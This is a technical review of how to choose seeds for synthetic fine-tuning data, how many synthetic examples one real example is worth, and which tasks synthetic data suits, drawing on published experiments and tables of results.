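The choice of seeds matters most when there are thousands to choose from. In one study with large seed pools, generating synthetic examples from the seeds that were hardest for the student model cut the synthetic data needed by a quarter to a half. In another study, with only 20 seeds per class, none of eight selection rules reliably beat random choice.

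Random sampling gives every seed the same chance of going into a prompt, so it copies any imbalance in the seed set. If most seeds are about password resets, most of the synthetic examples will be too.

Coverage methods try to correct that imbalance. They treat the seeds' embeddings as positions on a map, where similar texts lie close together, and pick seeds from all over the map or from its emptier regions. However, two emails can lie far apart because one is longer or angrier, even if staff would handle them the same way.

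Other methods test the student on the seed questions and generate new examples from those it answers wrongly or with low confidence. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, unguided generation produces too many examples of skills the student already has. But some of the hardest seeds may be mislabelled or very unusual.

### Expanding what the student is unsure about

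The fullest comparison of selection rules is *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, published by Microsoft researchers in December 2025. It borrows from active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling. The procedure is a loop:

1. The student answers the seed questions.
2. A rule scores each question, and the 1,000 with the highest scores go to the teacher.
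3. The teacher writes a new question based on each one, then a step-by-step answer.
4. The researchers add these examples to those from earlier rounds and retrain the student from its original state.

They ran the loop on four tasks, each with a different student. The last column gives the accuracy they reached by selecting on uncertainty.

| Task | Seeds | Student | Accuracy (synthetic examples) |
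|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,473 | Mistral 7B | 80.6% (10,000) |
| Math1-3 (the easiest three of MATH's five levels) | 3,504 | Llama 3 8B | 56.1% (10,000) |
| ProntoQA (true-or-false logic puzzles) | 2,880 | Qwen1.5 7B | 96.9% (8,000) |
| Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24) | 2,217 | Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% (6,000) |

GPT-4o was the teacher for the first three tasks. For Game of 24, o3-mini altered known solutions. For example, it turned 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24 into 4 × 26 − 10 × 8 = 24. The researchers verified that each result was correct.

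The uncertainty score is the student's loss on its own answer. For a question x and an answer ŷ of n tokens, it is

−(1/n) Σ log p(ŷ_j | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_(j−1)).

A high score means the student gave low probability to the words it generated. Computing the score doesn't require a correct answer, so it also works on unlabelled questions.

| Rule | Seeds it picks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Those with the highest loss on the student's own answer | Best overall |
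| Reward model | Those where a separate model rated the student's answer lowest | Slightly ahead of uncertainty on ProntoQA, worse than random on Game of 24 |
| Teacher as judge | Those where the teacher rated the student's answer poorly | Fairly good, but expensive |
| Lion | Equal numbers of easy and hard ones, as rated by the teacher | Little better than random |
| BADGE | Those that would change the student most, and in different ways | Little better than random |
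| Wrong answers only | Those the student got wrong | Much worse than random on GSM8K, about as good as uncertainty elsewhere |

Random selection needed 33% to 100% more synthetic data to match the best selection rule on each task. This range somewhat favors active selection, because the researchers identified the best rule for each task after seeing the results, while a developer has to choose one beforehand. Selecting by uncertainty is the obvious choice, but it wasn't the best on every task. The test sets also had only 200 to 500 questions.

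On GSM8K, expanding the questions the student was most confident about worked worse than expanding the uncertain ones. Drawing seeds at random, with high-scoring questions more likely to be picked, also did worse than taking the top 1,000, because the selection closely resembled an ordinary random sample.

Selection works because harder seeds lead to harder generated questions on average. The median uncertainty of the chosen seeds closely tracked that of the questions written from them. The correlation was weak for individual seed-question pairs, since the teacher might simplify one question and complicate the next. Choosing hard seeds therefore makes a large dataset harder but has little predictable effect on any single example.

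Using the teacher as a judge is expensive because the teacher must answer each seed question and then compare the two answers. The researchers conclude that the money would be better spent generating more data with a cheaper selection rule.

### Better answers to the same questions

The Microsoft researchers also fine-tuned each student on three training sets of equal size: 1,000 real examples, real questions with answers written by the teacher, and synthetic questions with answers written by the teacher. Both sets with the teacher's answers produced better results than the real examples on all four tasks.

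Replacing only the answers produced much of the gain, which the researchers attribute to better formatting and clearer step-by-step reasoning. A Game of 24 seed, for instance, includes only a one-line solution, while the synthetic version shows how to reach it. On that task, real questions with new answers did slightly better than fully synthetic examples, which suggests some of the invented questions were worse than the real ones.

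Before choosing among seeds, a developer should have a strong model write a fuller answer to each one and check it against the known answer. This is less likely to help when the answer is just a label.

### LLM2LLM: expanding only the mistakes

In an earlier method, *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) chose seeds only by the student's errors. They fine-tuned the student, Llama 2 7B, on a small seed set and tested it on the same seeds. For each seed it got wrong, GPT-3.5 wrote a new example that tested a similar idea. They then retrained the student from scratch on the seeds and all the new examples, and repeated this for ten rounds.

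They compared the method with AugGPT, which expands every seed, and with adding more real examples. These are the student's accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Seeds | Seeds alone | AugGPT | LLM2LLM | More real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 1.6 | 18.1 | 23.7 | 19.9 |
| CaseHOLD (legal holdings) | 100 | 28.8 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 37.1 |
| SNIPS (voice commands) | 70 | 60.1 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 89.0 |
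| TREC (types of question) | 60 | 26.2 | 32.8 | 78.8 | 89.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 20 | 52.9 | 88.1 | 92.7 | 72.9 |

The number of added examples was similar across methods, except on SNIPS, where LLM2LLM added 38 and the others 70.

LLM2LLM beat AugGPT on every task, but the margins are hard to interpret. On TREC, training on 90 real examples instead of 60 raised accuracy from 26% to 81%, so at that size a few more examples of any kind could evidently make a large difference. The two methods also differ in more than which seeds they expand, because AugGPT rephrases existing text while LLM2LLM writes new examples.

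Another experiment by Lee and colleagues better isolates the effect of targeting. They generated all the new GSM8K questions in a single step, five for each seed the student got wrong. This produced 490 questions, which means the student had failed about 98 of the 100 problems it had just trained on, so the rule selected almost every seed. The student reached 16.3%, compared with 23.7% in the ten-round version, which added 471 questions, or about 47 per round. Updating the targets as the student's errors changed seems to have helped, although the single-step version also asked the teacher for several questions at once, which may have made them more alike.

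Lee and colleagues expanded only real seeds because some generated examples contained logical errors that could spread. When they expanded synthetic examples as well, the GSM8K training set grew by 4,302 examples instead of 471, but accuracy fell to 18.3%.

Expanding only wrong answers helped Llama 2 on GSM8K but did worse than random selection with Mistral 7B in the Microsoft study, possibly because the two models made different kinds of mistakes. Llama 2 initially failed nearly every problem, so its mistakes included plenty of ordinary ones. Mistral 7B was stronger and had a much larger seed pool, and the problems it still got wrong may have been unusually hard or badly worded. No experiment has tested this explanation.

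### Filling gaps on an embedding map

Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, looked for parts of a training set with few examples. They started from MetaMathQA, a public set of about 400,000 maths questions that the student models had already trained on. A student's accuracy was higher in regions of the embedding space with more training examples (r = 0.81).

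The researchers reduced the embeddings to a two- or three-dimensional map and moved a small window across it. In one case, most windows contained 30 to 50 examples, and those with fewer than 10 counted as sparse. The researchers took two seeds from opposite sides of each sparse region and averaged the seeds' embeddings. The student model turned this average back into rough text, and Mistral Large used the text and both seeds to write a new problem.

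| Student and test | Random, 500 examples | Embedding, 500 | Random, 4,500 | Embedding, 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3 8B, GSM8K | 76.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 82.4% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 35.4% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Granite 3 8B, MATH | 22.5% | 24.9% | 24.0% | 28.2% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, MATH | 28.0% | 34.2% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 21.4% | 24.4% | 22.9% | 24.8% |

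The embedding method won every comparison in this table, and its lead averaged about two points at 4,500 examples. It lost one comparison at 1,000 examples (32.1% against 35.7% for Granite 3.1 on MATH). The 27-point lead for Mistral is somewhat suspect because the random score of 35.4% is identical to the score before fine-tuning.

The experiment also changed more than the choice of seeds. In the random condition, the teacher received one seed and wrote a similar problem, while in the embedding condition it combined two seeds and a partial draft. Combining two random seeds might have produced some of the same gain.

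*Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) applies the idea to medicine, using embeddings to pick varied clinical notes for 650 prompts, each with five notes. But good coverage of the inputs doesn't guarantee good training data. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) notes that two equally useful questions can affect a student model differently if one comes with a worse answer. When Guo and colleagues used embeddings to choose varied answers instead of varied questions, they found no consistent gain.

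### SeDi-Instruct: replacing seeds during training

*SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) changes the seed pool while the student model trains. It starts with the seeds from Self-Instruct and puts three in each prompt. Every ten training steps, it finds the batch with the largest gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the data pushes the model's parameters to change. It then adds instructions from that batch to the pool if they differ enough from the existing seeds.

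Kim and colleagues scored each seed by the fraction of instructions generated from prompts containing it that passed a word-overlap filter. If those prompts had produced 30 instructions and 25 had passed, the seed would score 0.83. They removed seeds with low scores from the pool.

A Llama 3 8B model trained on 30,164 of the resulting instructions averaged 46.9 on four benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for ordinary Self-Instruct. The paper reports this as a 5.2% improvement, which appears to be the average of the relative gains on each benchmark. Most of it comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 4.6 to 5.4. With a weaker generator, the lead grew to about two points. The method also needed 36% fewer calls to the generator, but this was because its filter was looser. The comparison changed the filter, the batches and the seeds together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing seeds.

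The removal rule is also risky for a narrow task. Its lowest-scoring seeds included sorting a list and writing a regular expression, while recommendation letters scored highly. New sorting tasks share a lot of wording, so the rule penalises them even when they are useful. Because the replacements are synthetic, the pool also gradually loses its real examples.

### How much do random draws differ?

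Choosing seeds carefully would matter even for small sets if random seed sets of the same size produced very different student models. The best test of this is by Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Use Random Selection for Now*. For seven text-classification datasets, they drew 20 seeds per class and had three language models write five new examples from each seed. They used eight selection rules or random choice to pick which seeds the prompt showed as examples, or showed none. They repeated this with three different draws of seeds, giving 63 combinations of dataset, language model and draw.

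When the test data came from the same source as the seeds, random choice was best in 20 of the 63 cases, more than any other method. Showing the most similar examples came next, with 16. When the test data came from a different source, random choice was best in 6 cases. Picking dissimilar synthetic examples did best there, with 14. The improvements were small, and gains with one draw of seeds tended to disappear with another.

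Average scores may not change much between draws because different random draws tend to cover about the same number of kinds of case. If there are 50 equally common kinds, 20 random seeds cover 16.6 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, while a perfect selection would cover 20. But different draws miss different kinds, so the student's handling of refund disputes, for example, could vary a great deal even when the average is stable.

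Few studies have directly measured how much the choice of seeds matters. Deng and colleagues ran DataEvolver with three different sets of 20 seeds and found standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.85 points. But DataEvolver takes its content from raw records, so results could vary more in a pipeline that expands the seeds directly.

Chance in generation and training causes differences of a similar size. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), which teaches models to use private code libraries, regenerating the data and retraining four times gave standard deviations of 0.33 to 1.49 points. Small training sets increase this variation. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.59 points between two runs on a fifth of its data, while four runs on the full set differed by about a tenth of a point. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points,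 the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a two-point gain from a new seed set is weak evidence until several runs confirm it.

### When selection is worth the cost

Active selection mainly reduces the number of examples that must be generated, and these are usually cheap. Random generation would need roughly 13,300 to 20,000 examples to match 10,000 actively selected ones. At the one to two cents per example that Banerjee and colleagues reported for chat data, the extra examples would cost $33 to $200. Saving that amount hardly justifies building a loop that retrains the student every round. Selection makes more sense if people review every example, or if each example is a long and expensive agent session.

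Choosing seeds carefully could also help with labelling. A company with 5,000 old emails and enough staff time to label 100 could use embeddings to find varied ones, or the student model's uncertainty to find difficult ones. This would save expert time rather than generation costs, though the experiments above didn't test it.

A developer with fewer than a few hundred seeds is probably better off using them all. The Microsoft study selected 1,000 seeds per round, between 13% and 45% of its pools. A developer who kept 13 of 100 seeds would have to reuse each one nearly eight times as often to generate the same amount of data, and heavy reuse limited small seed sets in Chan and colleagues' experiments. Small sets also give poor estimates of where a student is weak. With eight emails of each type, two errors on one type and four on another could easily be due to chance.

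The student's errors can still guide generation without removing any seeds. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* and *CRAFT* (2026) both turn failures into descriptions of weak skills, which go into the generator's prompt. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) tested a similar approach on an 8-billion-parameter agent. After the first round, the agent failed mostly on tasks with many actions that changed data, so the system generated more of those tasks. The agent's score rose from 0.607 to 0.655 and then 0.726 over three rounds. With the same generation budget but no feedback, it rose from 0.607 to 0.627, then fell to 0.613.

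## How many synthetic examples is one real example worth?

In experiments, one real example has been worth anywhere from less than two synthetic examples to more than a thousand. Much of this variation is expected, because the exchange rate k (the number of synthetic examples that give the same gain as one real example) usually rises as more synthetic data is added.

### Replacing real data and adding to it

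Researchers compare real and synthetic data in two ways. In a replacement experiment, they replace real examples with synthetic ones and keep the training set the same size. In an addition experiment, they keep all the real examples and add synthetic ones.

Brundage (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, tested both adding synthetic notes to real ones and replacing real notes with synthetic ones. The study trained PetBERT, a small model pretrained on veterinary records, to find names, dates and other identifiers in vets' notes so that they can be removed. It had 1,249 real notes for training and 10,382 synthetic ones. The main measure was leakage, the share of 3,750 test notes in which the model missed at least one identifier. Adding all the synthetic notes cut leakage from 6.32% to 4.02%, but replacing 95% of the real notes raised it from 3.64% to 5.45%.

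These results are compatible. Suppose k is 10, so that a synthetic note is worth a tenth of a real one. Adding a synthetic note then gains a tenth of a real note's value, while replacing a real note with a synthetic one loses nine tenths. Adding synthetic notes helps and replacing real notes with them hurts whenever k is above 1, so the claims that synthetic data "works" and that it "cannot replace" real data may describe the same dataset.

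Addition experiments also tend to overstate the value of synthetic data, because a larger training set usually means more training. When Brundage repeated the addition experiment with five random seeds, leakage fell only from 3.81% to 3.49%. In another test, every student took the same number of training steps, so the one with only real notes trained on each note more times. Leakage was then 3.50% with real notes alone, 3.43% with half synthetic notes and 3.44% with 90%. Most of the benefit had come from longer training, which requires no new data, real or synthetic.

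### Ashok and May's replacement experiment

Ashok and May (2024) measured the exchange rate most directly, in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*. They used eight datasets in which a model works from a passage of text. In four of them (FEVER, SciFact, WANLI and FACTIFY), the model judges whether a claim is true according to the passage, and in the other four (ROPES, CoQA, QAConv and FairyTaleQA), it answers a question. They used GPT-3.5 to write the synthetic examples and Llama 3 8B as the student, both of which are now old models.

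GPT-3.5 received the passage from each real example and wrote a new claim or question, with an answer. Each prompt also contained three real examples, drawn at random from the full training set. A "purely synthetic" set therefore still depended on thousands of real examples as seeds. When GPT-3.5 wasn't given a label, about 90% of the claims it wrote were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the real data, so the researchers told it which label each claim should have.

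The question-answering results are BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale of 0 to 100, the overlap of short word sequences with the correct answer.

| Dataset | 0% synthetic | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.1 | 38.7 | 46.4 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 67.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

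Replacing 90% of the real data with synthetic data lowered scores only slightly, and on ROPES the score rose. Replacing the remaining 10% as well clearly lowered scores on every question-answering dataset. The pattern was the same on almost all fact verification datasets.

Ashok and May then looked more closely at the last tenth, with 5,000 training examples in total (500 for SciFact). These are averages over three runs:

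| Dataset | 250 real examples | 125 real examples | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 30.3 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairyTaleQA | 38.8 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv | 37.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES | 68.7 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

In all twelve runs, the student model trained with 125 real examples beat the one trained with none. Real data also helped other students with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it helped when GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the synthetic data. With only 1,000 training examples, the results were noisier, and in a minority of cases the real data didn't help.

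### Why do the last few real examples matter so much?

Diminishing returns explain part of the drop. If a score rises with the logarithm of the number of real examples, going from 5,000 to 500 lowers it as much as going from 500 to 50. Replacing 90% of 5,000 real examples leaves 500, so the score falls by that amount once. Replacing the rest takes the number past 50 to zero, so the score falls by the same amount again and then further.

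But 125 real examples did about as well as 250 on three of the four datasets, so the student seems to have learned something that takes few examples, plausibly the form of the answers. Synthetic answers were longer than human ones, and a student trained only on them would probably write long answers too. On CoQA, exact matches fell from 36.2% to 13.6% when the last tenth of the real examples was removed. Two looser measures check whether the student's answer contains the reference answer and whether the reference answer contains the student's. One fell by about half, and the other stayed at 58.2%. This would be expected if many answers had the right content but the wrong length.

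Form can't fully explain the drop, because all three of these measures fell by 8 to 11 points on ROPES. But another experiment suggests that the sharp drop is related to a dataset's own conventions. When Ashok and May trained on some fact-verification datasets and tested on another, accuracy declined steadily as synthetic data replaced real data, with no sudden fall when the last real examples were replaced. Accuracy on FEVER went from 83.0% with real data to 78.9% with 75% synthetic data and 76.0% with synthetic data alone. Real examples were still better than synthetic ones, but a small number of them had no disproportionate effect.

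This makes the first hundred or so real examples unusually valuable as training data, even if they have already served as seeds. Leaving them out of the final training set would save no work, because the developer has already collected them.

### Turning a score into a number of examples

Ashok and May estimated the exchange rate in three steps:

1. They trained students on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the curve y = a₀ + a₁·log x, where x is the number of synthetic examples and y is the score.
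2. They took sets of 1,000, 2,000 and more synthetic examples, added 200 real ones to each, and measured the new score, y*.
3. They solved the curve for the synthetic-only set that would reach the same score: x = e^((y* − a₀)/a₁).

The difference between this x and the synthetic set they started with is the number of extra synthetic examples that 200 real ones are worth. Every starting size gives its own estimate, so there is a distribution for each dataset:

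| Dataset | Mean | Median | Middle half of the estimates | Median per real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 | 85 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 | 30 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 | 185 |
| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 | 1 |

On WANLI, 200 real examples were worth more than 17,000 synthetic ones. For FairyTaleQA, the researchers put the figure at about 200,000, which is close to the mean but more than five times the median. They advise against reading such numbers literally and take them as a sign that human data may allow scores that no amount of synthetic data can reach.

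The negative values for FEVER arose because scores had stopped rising, so chance alone could put y* below the curve. The FEVER results can also be checked without the curve. The student reached 89.25% with 3,000 synthetic and 200 real examples, and matching that took at least 2,000 more synthetic examples. That is at least ten synthetic examples per real one, well above the median of 1.

### Why the estimates explode

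On a logarithmic curve, each extra point requires multiplying the dataset by a fixed factor. If a set of x₀ synthetic examples lies on the curve and the real examples raise the score by Δ points, the equivalent number of extra synthetic examples is

x₀·(e^(Δ/a₁) − 1).

Suppose that doubling the synthetic data adds one point. The 200 real examples are then worth this many synthetic ones:

| Gain from 200 real examples | Starting from 1,000 synthetic | Starting from 5,000 | Starting from 20,000 |
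|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 points | 3,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 points | 31,000 | 155,000 | 620,000 |
| 10 points | 1,023,000 | 5,115,000 | 20,460,000 |

Small errors in the measured gain also cause large errors in the estimate. If the measured gain is 5 points but the true gain is 4, the estimate is about twice as high as it should be, and a one-point error is common on tests of this size. A few large overestimates can pull up the mean, so the medians are safer.

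The table also shows why no single rate exists. If a set of real examples has the same effect on the score for two developers, it is worth 20 times as many synthetic examples to the one who has 20,000 of them as to the one who has 1,000. The rate depends on the real data too, since the first 200 real examples usually help more than the next 200.

A logarithmic curve never levels off, so large extrapolations from it overestimate what synthetic data can do. In the earlier experiment with 100 maths seeds, students trained on new answers stopped improving at about 34%. If a few real examples had raised their score to 40%, a fitted logarithm would have given a huge but finite number of new answers as the equivalent, even though no number would have reached 40%.

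### The price rule

If a real example costs c_real and a synthetic one costs c_syn, the next real example is the better purchase when

c_real < k·c_syn.

On WANLI, human annotation is the better purchase if a human example costs less than about 73 times as much as a synthetic one. The current version of Ashok and May's paper still has this backwards, putting the threshold at a synthetic example costing more than 73 times as much as a human one. The paper does not derive the 73, and the WANLI table suggests a ratio of 85 to 88. Using the paper's figure, if synthetic examples cost one cent each, another real one is worth buying at up to about 73 cents.

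Based on the medians and Banerjee and colleagues' price ratio of roughly 130, money would be better spent on more synthetic examples for WANLI and ROPES, and on real examples for FairyTaleQA.

The ratio falls from 130 to about 12 if someone spends ten cents' worth of time checking each one-cent synthetic example, which raises its cost to eleven cents. With a generator as expensive as GPT-5.2 Pro was in the sentiment study, paying people would be better value even if k were only 2.

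Because k grows with the amount of synthetic data, it often makes sense to buy synthetic examples first and real ones later. Suppose that, on the invented curve above, with one point per doubling, 200 real examples add two points and cost $260, at $1.30 each. Gaining two points from synthetic data takes two doublings, or three times as many new examples as the developer already has. At one cent each, those cost less than $260 until the synthetic set reaches about 8,700 examples, after which the real examples are cheaper.

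### A ceiling on what synthetic data is worth

*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) explains the rising rate with a statistical model that doesn't use a logarithm. "Surrogate" data is any cheaper substitute for real data, including synthetic data.

In the simplest version of the problem, someone estimates d unknown averages from noisy samples. With n real samples, the expected error is d/n. Synthetic samples are equally noisy, but their averages also differ slightly from the real ones, by a total squared distance B. Adding more synthetic samples reduces the error from noise but not B.

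If the analyst pools n real and m synthetic samples and treats them alike, the error is

(m/(n + m))²·B + d/(n + m).

The second part shrinks as m grows, but the first part grows towards B. With enough synthetic data, the real samples hardly count.

The alternative is to give the synthetic set as a whole a weight α and the real set 1 − α. With the best α, the formula of Jain and colleagues rearranges to an error of d/(n + w), where

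w = d/(B + d/m).

So w is the number of real samples that the m synthetic ones are worth. However large m becomes, w can't exceed d/B. Here are the values for 1,000 real samples with d = 100 and B = 0.5, which gives a ceiling of 200:

| Synthetic samples | Error, all samples treated alike | Error, best weighting | Worth in real samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.094 | 67 |
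| 1,000 | 0.175 | 0.086 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 0.422 | 0.084 | 196 |
| Unlimited | 0.500 | 0.083 | 200 |

The exchange rate for the next real sample follows by differentiating w. With C for the ceiling d/B,

k = (1 + m/C)².

The number of synthetic examples that one real example is worth, k, starts at 1 and rises to 4 at 200 synthetic samples, 36 at 1,000, and about 2,600 at 10,000. The generator's quality affects k through the ceiling, C. If a better generator halves B, C doubles, and k at 1,000 synthetic samples falls from 36 to about 12.

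In this model, no amount of synthetic data alone can bring the error below B. If real and synthetic data together do, then no number of synthetic examples is equivalent to the real ones. Ashok and May interpret their FairyTaleQA result this way.

Fine-tuning a language model is much more complicated than estimating averages. For the general case, Jain and colleagues propose an approximate law. Let T(n) be the avoidable error after training on n real examples alone, S(m) the same after training on m surrogate examples alone, and S∞ its value with unlimited surrogate data. The avoidable error of the weighted mixture is then about

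α²·S∞ + [α²·(S(m) − S∞)^(1/β) + (1 − α)²·T(n)^(1/β)]^β,

where β describes how fast error falls as real data grows. A few training runs on each source alone are enough to estimate all of these quantities and predict the best mix.

The law predicted test errors well when the real data was IMDB film reviews and the surrogate data was Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and also on images and cancer records. People rather than language models wrote the surrogate reviews, and the models being trained were small classifiers, so the law is best treated as a hypothesis for fine-tuning. A developer can easily try the advice on weighting by repeating the real examples in the training set and using held-out real examples to choose how many times.

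Survey researchers have found the same limit. They use "effective sample size" to mean the number of human respondents that a language model's simulated answers can stand in for. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) points out that more simulated answers reduce random noise but not any mismatch between the model and people. The models tested could stand in for far fewer respondents on middle-school maths questions than on social opinions. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) calculates the effective sample size by multiplying the number of synthetic answers by the weight they can safely be given, and applies this to GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini.

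Adding synthetic data can still be useful. In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025), combining real and synthetic data raised the effective sample size by more than 50% in the best case, as if 100 real examples had become over 150. Estimates from synthetic data alone were badly biased. All this work concerns statistical estimates, so the numbers don't transfer to fine-tuning, but the distinction between noise and mismatch still applies.

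### Is there a best mix?

Several theories predict an ideal proportion of synthetic data. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) show that test error can fall and then rise as the synthetic share grows. In their model, the best number of synthetic examples is proportional to the number of real examples raised to a power between 0.75 and 0.78. With ten times as much real data, the best amount of synthetic data would be about six times as large, so the ideal synthetic share falls as real data increases. They tested the prediction on images, including brain scans.

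In the model of Shidani and colleagues, a larger synthetic set automatically gets more weight. This explains why the model produces a U-shape, even though more synthetic data always helped in the weighted column of the last table. A developer who can set the weight separately has less reason to limit the amount of synthetic data.

In theory, real data is also needed because it covers rare cases that a generator misses. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, assume that kinds of knowledge follow a power law, with the frequency of the i-th most common kind proportional to i^(−b), and that a generator produces only the c most common kinds. Under these assumptions, a model trained on both sources learns the common kinds quickly, plateaus when the training set reaches a size of around c^b, and improves again at around c^b/π, where π is the share of real data.

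The second size times π is the number of real examples at that point. It equals c^b whatever the mix, so adding synthetic data does not reduce it. If c is 100 and b is 1.5, the student needs on the order of 1,000 real examples to leave the plateau. It reaches that number at about 10,000 total examples if 10% are real, and at about 40,000 if 2.5% are real. The researchers observed the three phases in an image task with a known long tail. A strong generator may produce many rare cases, so the assumption of a sharp cut-off is probably too pessimistic for familiar subjects.

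In the pretraining experiments in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a mix of about 30% rephrased synthetic text and 70% web text worked best across the scales tested. For synthetic textbooks, the best share was often below 5% with smaller models and datasets. That much variation between two kinds of synthetic text is a reason not to apply these percentages to fine-tuning.

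Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixes of human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on the human data. Synthetic examples are so cheap that even the 95% split for chat gave about 9,500 human examples and 64,000 synthetic ones. The average result of a mix almost never beat the better of the two sources alone. On summarisation, Llama 3.1 8B won 52% to 56% of comparisons after training on mixes, 59% after training on human data alone and 72% after its best synthetic run.

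They pooled the examples without weighting them, which by the formula above can make a mix perform worse than the better of its two sources. But these mixes performed worse than both sources, which never happens with pooled sets in the toy model. Overtraining may have contributed. As the purely synthetic set for summarisation grew, Llama's results declined and the share of responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 1.6% to 8.1%.

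These results are consistent with the finding that adding 125 real examples to 5,000 synthetic ones helps, because the mixes all contained thousands of human examples. Banerjee and colleagues leave the effect of small, targeted additions to future work.

### Has the rate changed with newer generators?

No published study seems to have repeated Ashok and May's calculation with a current generator on the same datasets. Newer experiments give lower figures, but for different tasks and measures.

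*AirQA* (2025), a set of questions about AI research, includes one such comparison. A student model scored 15.24 without training, 19.98 after training on 400 human-written examples, and 19.74 after training on 1,000 generated ones. This suggests that one human-written example was worth about 2.5 generated ones. Each example took a person 20 minutes and the generator 20 seconds, so generating the larger set was still much faster. However, nearly all of the gain came from one of the four question types, and the generated set may have stopped helping well before 1,000 examples. A model wrote the worked solutions for both sets, so only the questions differed in origin.

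On summarisation, the rate was even lower. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, Llama's best synthetic run used at most about 15,500 examples and beat the run with 10,000 human ones, so a human example was worth less than about 1.6 synthetic ones on average. A language model judged these summaries, and it may prefer the way other models write. But human judges agreed with it in 66% to 78% of cases, about as often as they agreed with each other.

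The rate can even be negative. Qwen 2.5 7B won 41% of comparisons before any training on summaries, 20% after training on 230 human examples and 42% after 6,000. On the chat task, training on one human dataset built from Reddit votes made all three student models worse. On a few reasoning tasks described earlier, synthetic sets beat real ones of equal size, so the average rate there is below 1.

Other recent results look more like the old ones. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) fine-tuned classifiers in many languages on either human-labelled or synthetic examples, in equal numbers. There was little difference up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, more human-labelled data kept helping, while the gains from more synthetic data began to level off. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 10% in languages with little or moderate training data and up to 5% in widely used ones. *Data Generation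 Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) started from 100 real examples and added synthetic ones. On almost all tasks, the mix did no better than the same total number of real examples.

Better generators have probably lowered the number of synthetic examples needed to match one real example in cases where they write better answers than the people who made the dataset. There is less evidence that they have removed the plateau. A developer who reads that one real example is worth 85 synthetic ones, or 2.5, needs to know how many synthetic examples the student already had, because in the simple model above both figures can come from the same generator. With a ceiling of 200, k is 2.5 at about 116 synthetic examples and 85 at about 1,640.

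## On which tasks can synthetic data stand in for scarce real data?

The number of synthetic examples needed to replace a real one also depends on the task. In mathematics, where a program can check the result, generated answers often make better training data than human-written ones. Synthetic data does worst where the right answer follows the conventions of a particular hospital or publisher, because the generator may never have been exposed to them. The choice of baseline matters too, because a model fine-tuned on synthetic data can easily beat the same model without fine-tuning and still do worse than one fine-tuned on more real data.

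### Mathematics and code

Many public maths datasets include worked solutions written by people. To compare these with generated solutions, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three student models on the same questions, up to 1,000 per task, with different sets of answers. People wrote one set, GPT-4o wrote another, and GPT-4o produced a further set by rewording the human solutions without changing their logic. These are the student models' accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs (MBPP is a set of short Python exercises).

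| Task and student | Human solutions | Human solutions, reworded | GPT-4o's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 67.8 | 74.2 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| MATH algebra, Mistral 7B | 19.4 | 23.8 | 32.4 |
| MATH algebra, Llama 3 8B | 40.4 | 44.4 | 55.9 |
| MATH algebra, Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MBPP, Mistral 7B | 32.5 | 30.6 | 36.2 |
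| MBPP, Llama 3 8B | 44.5 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

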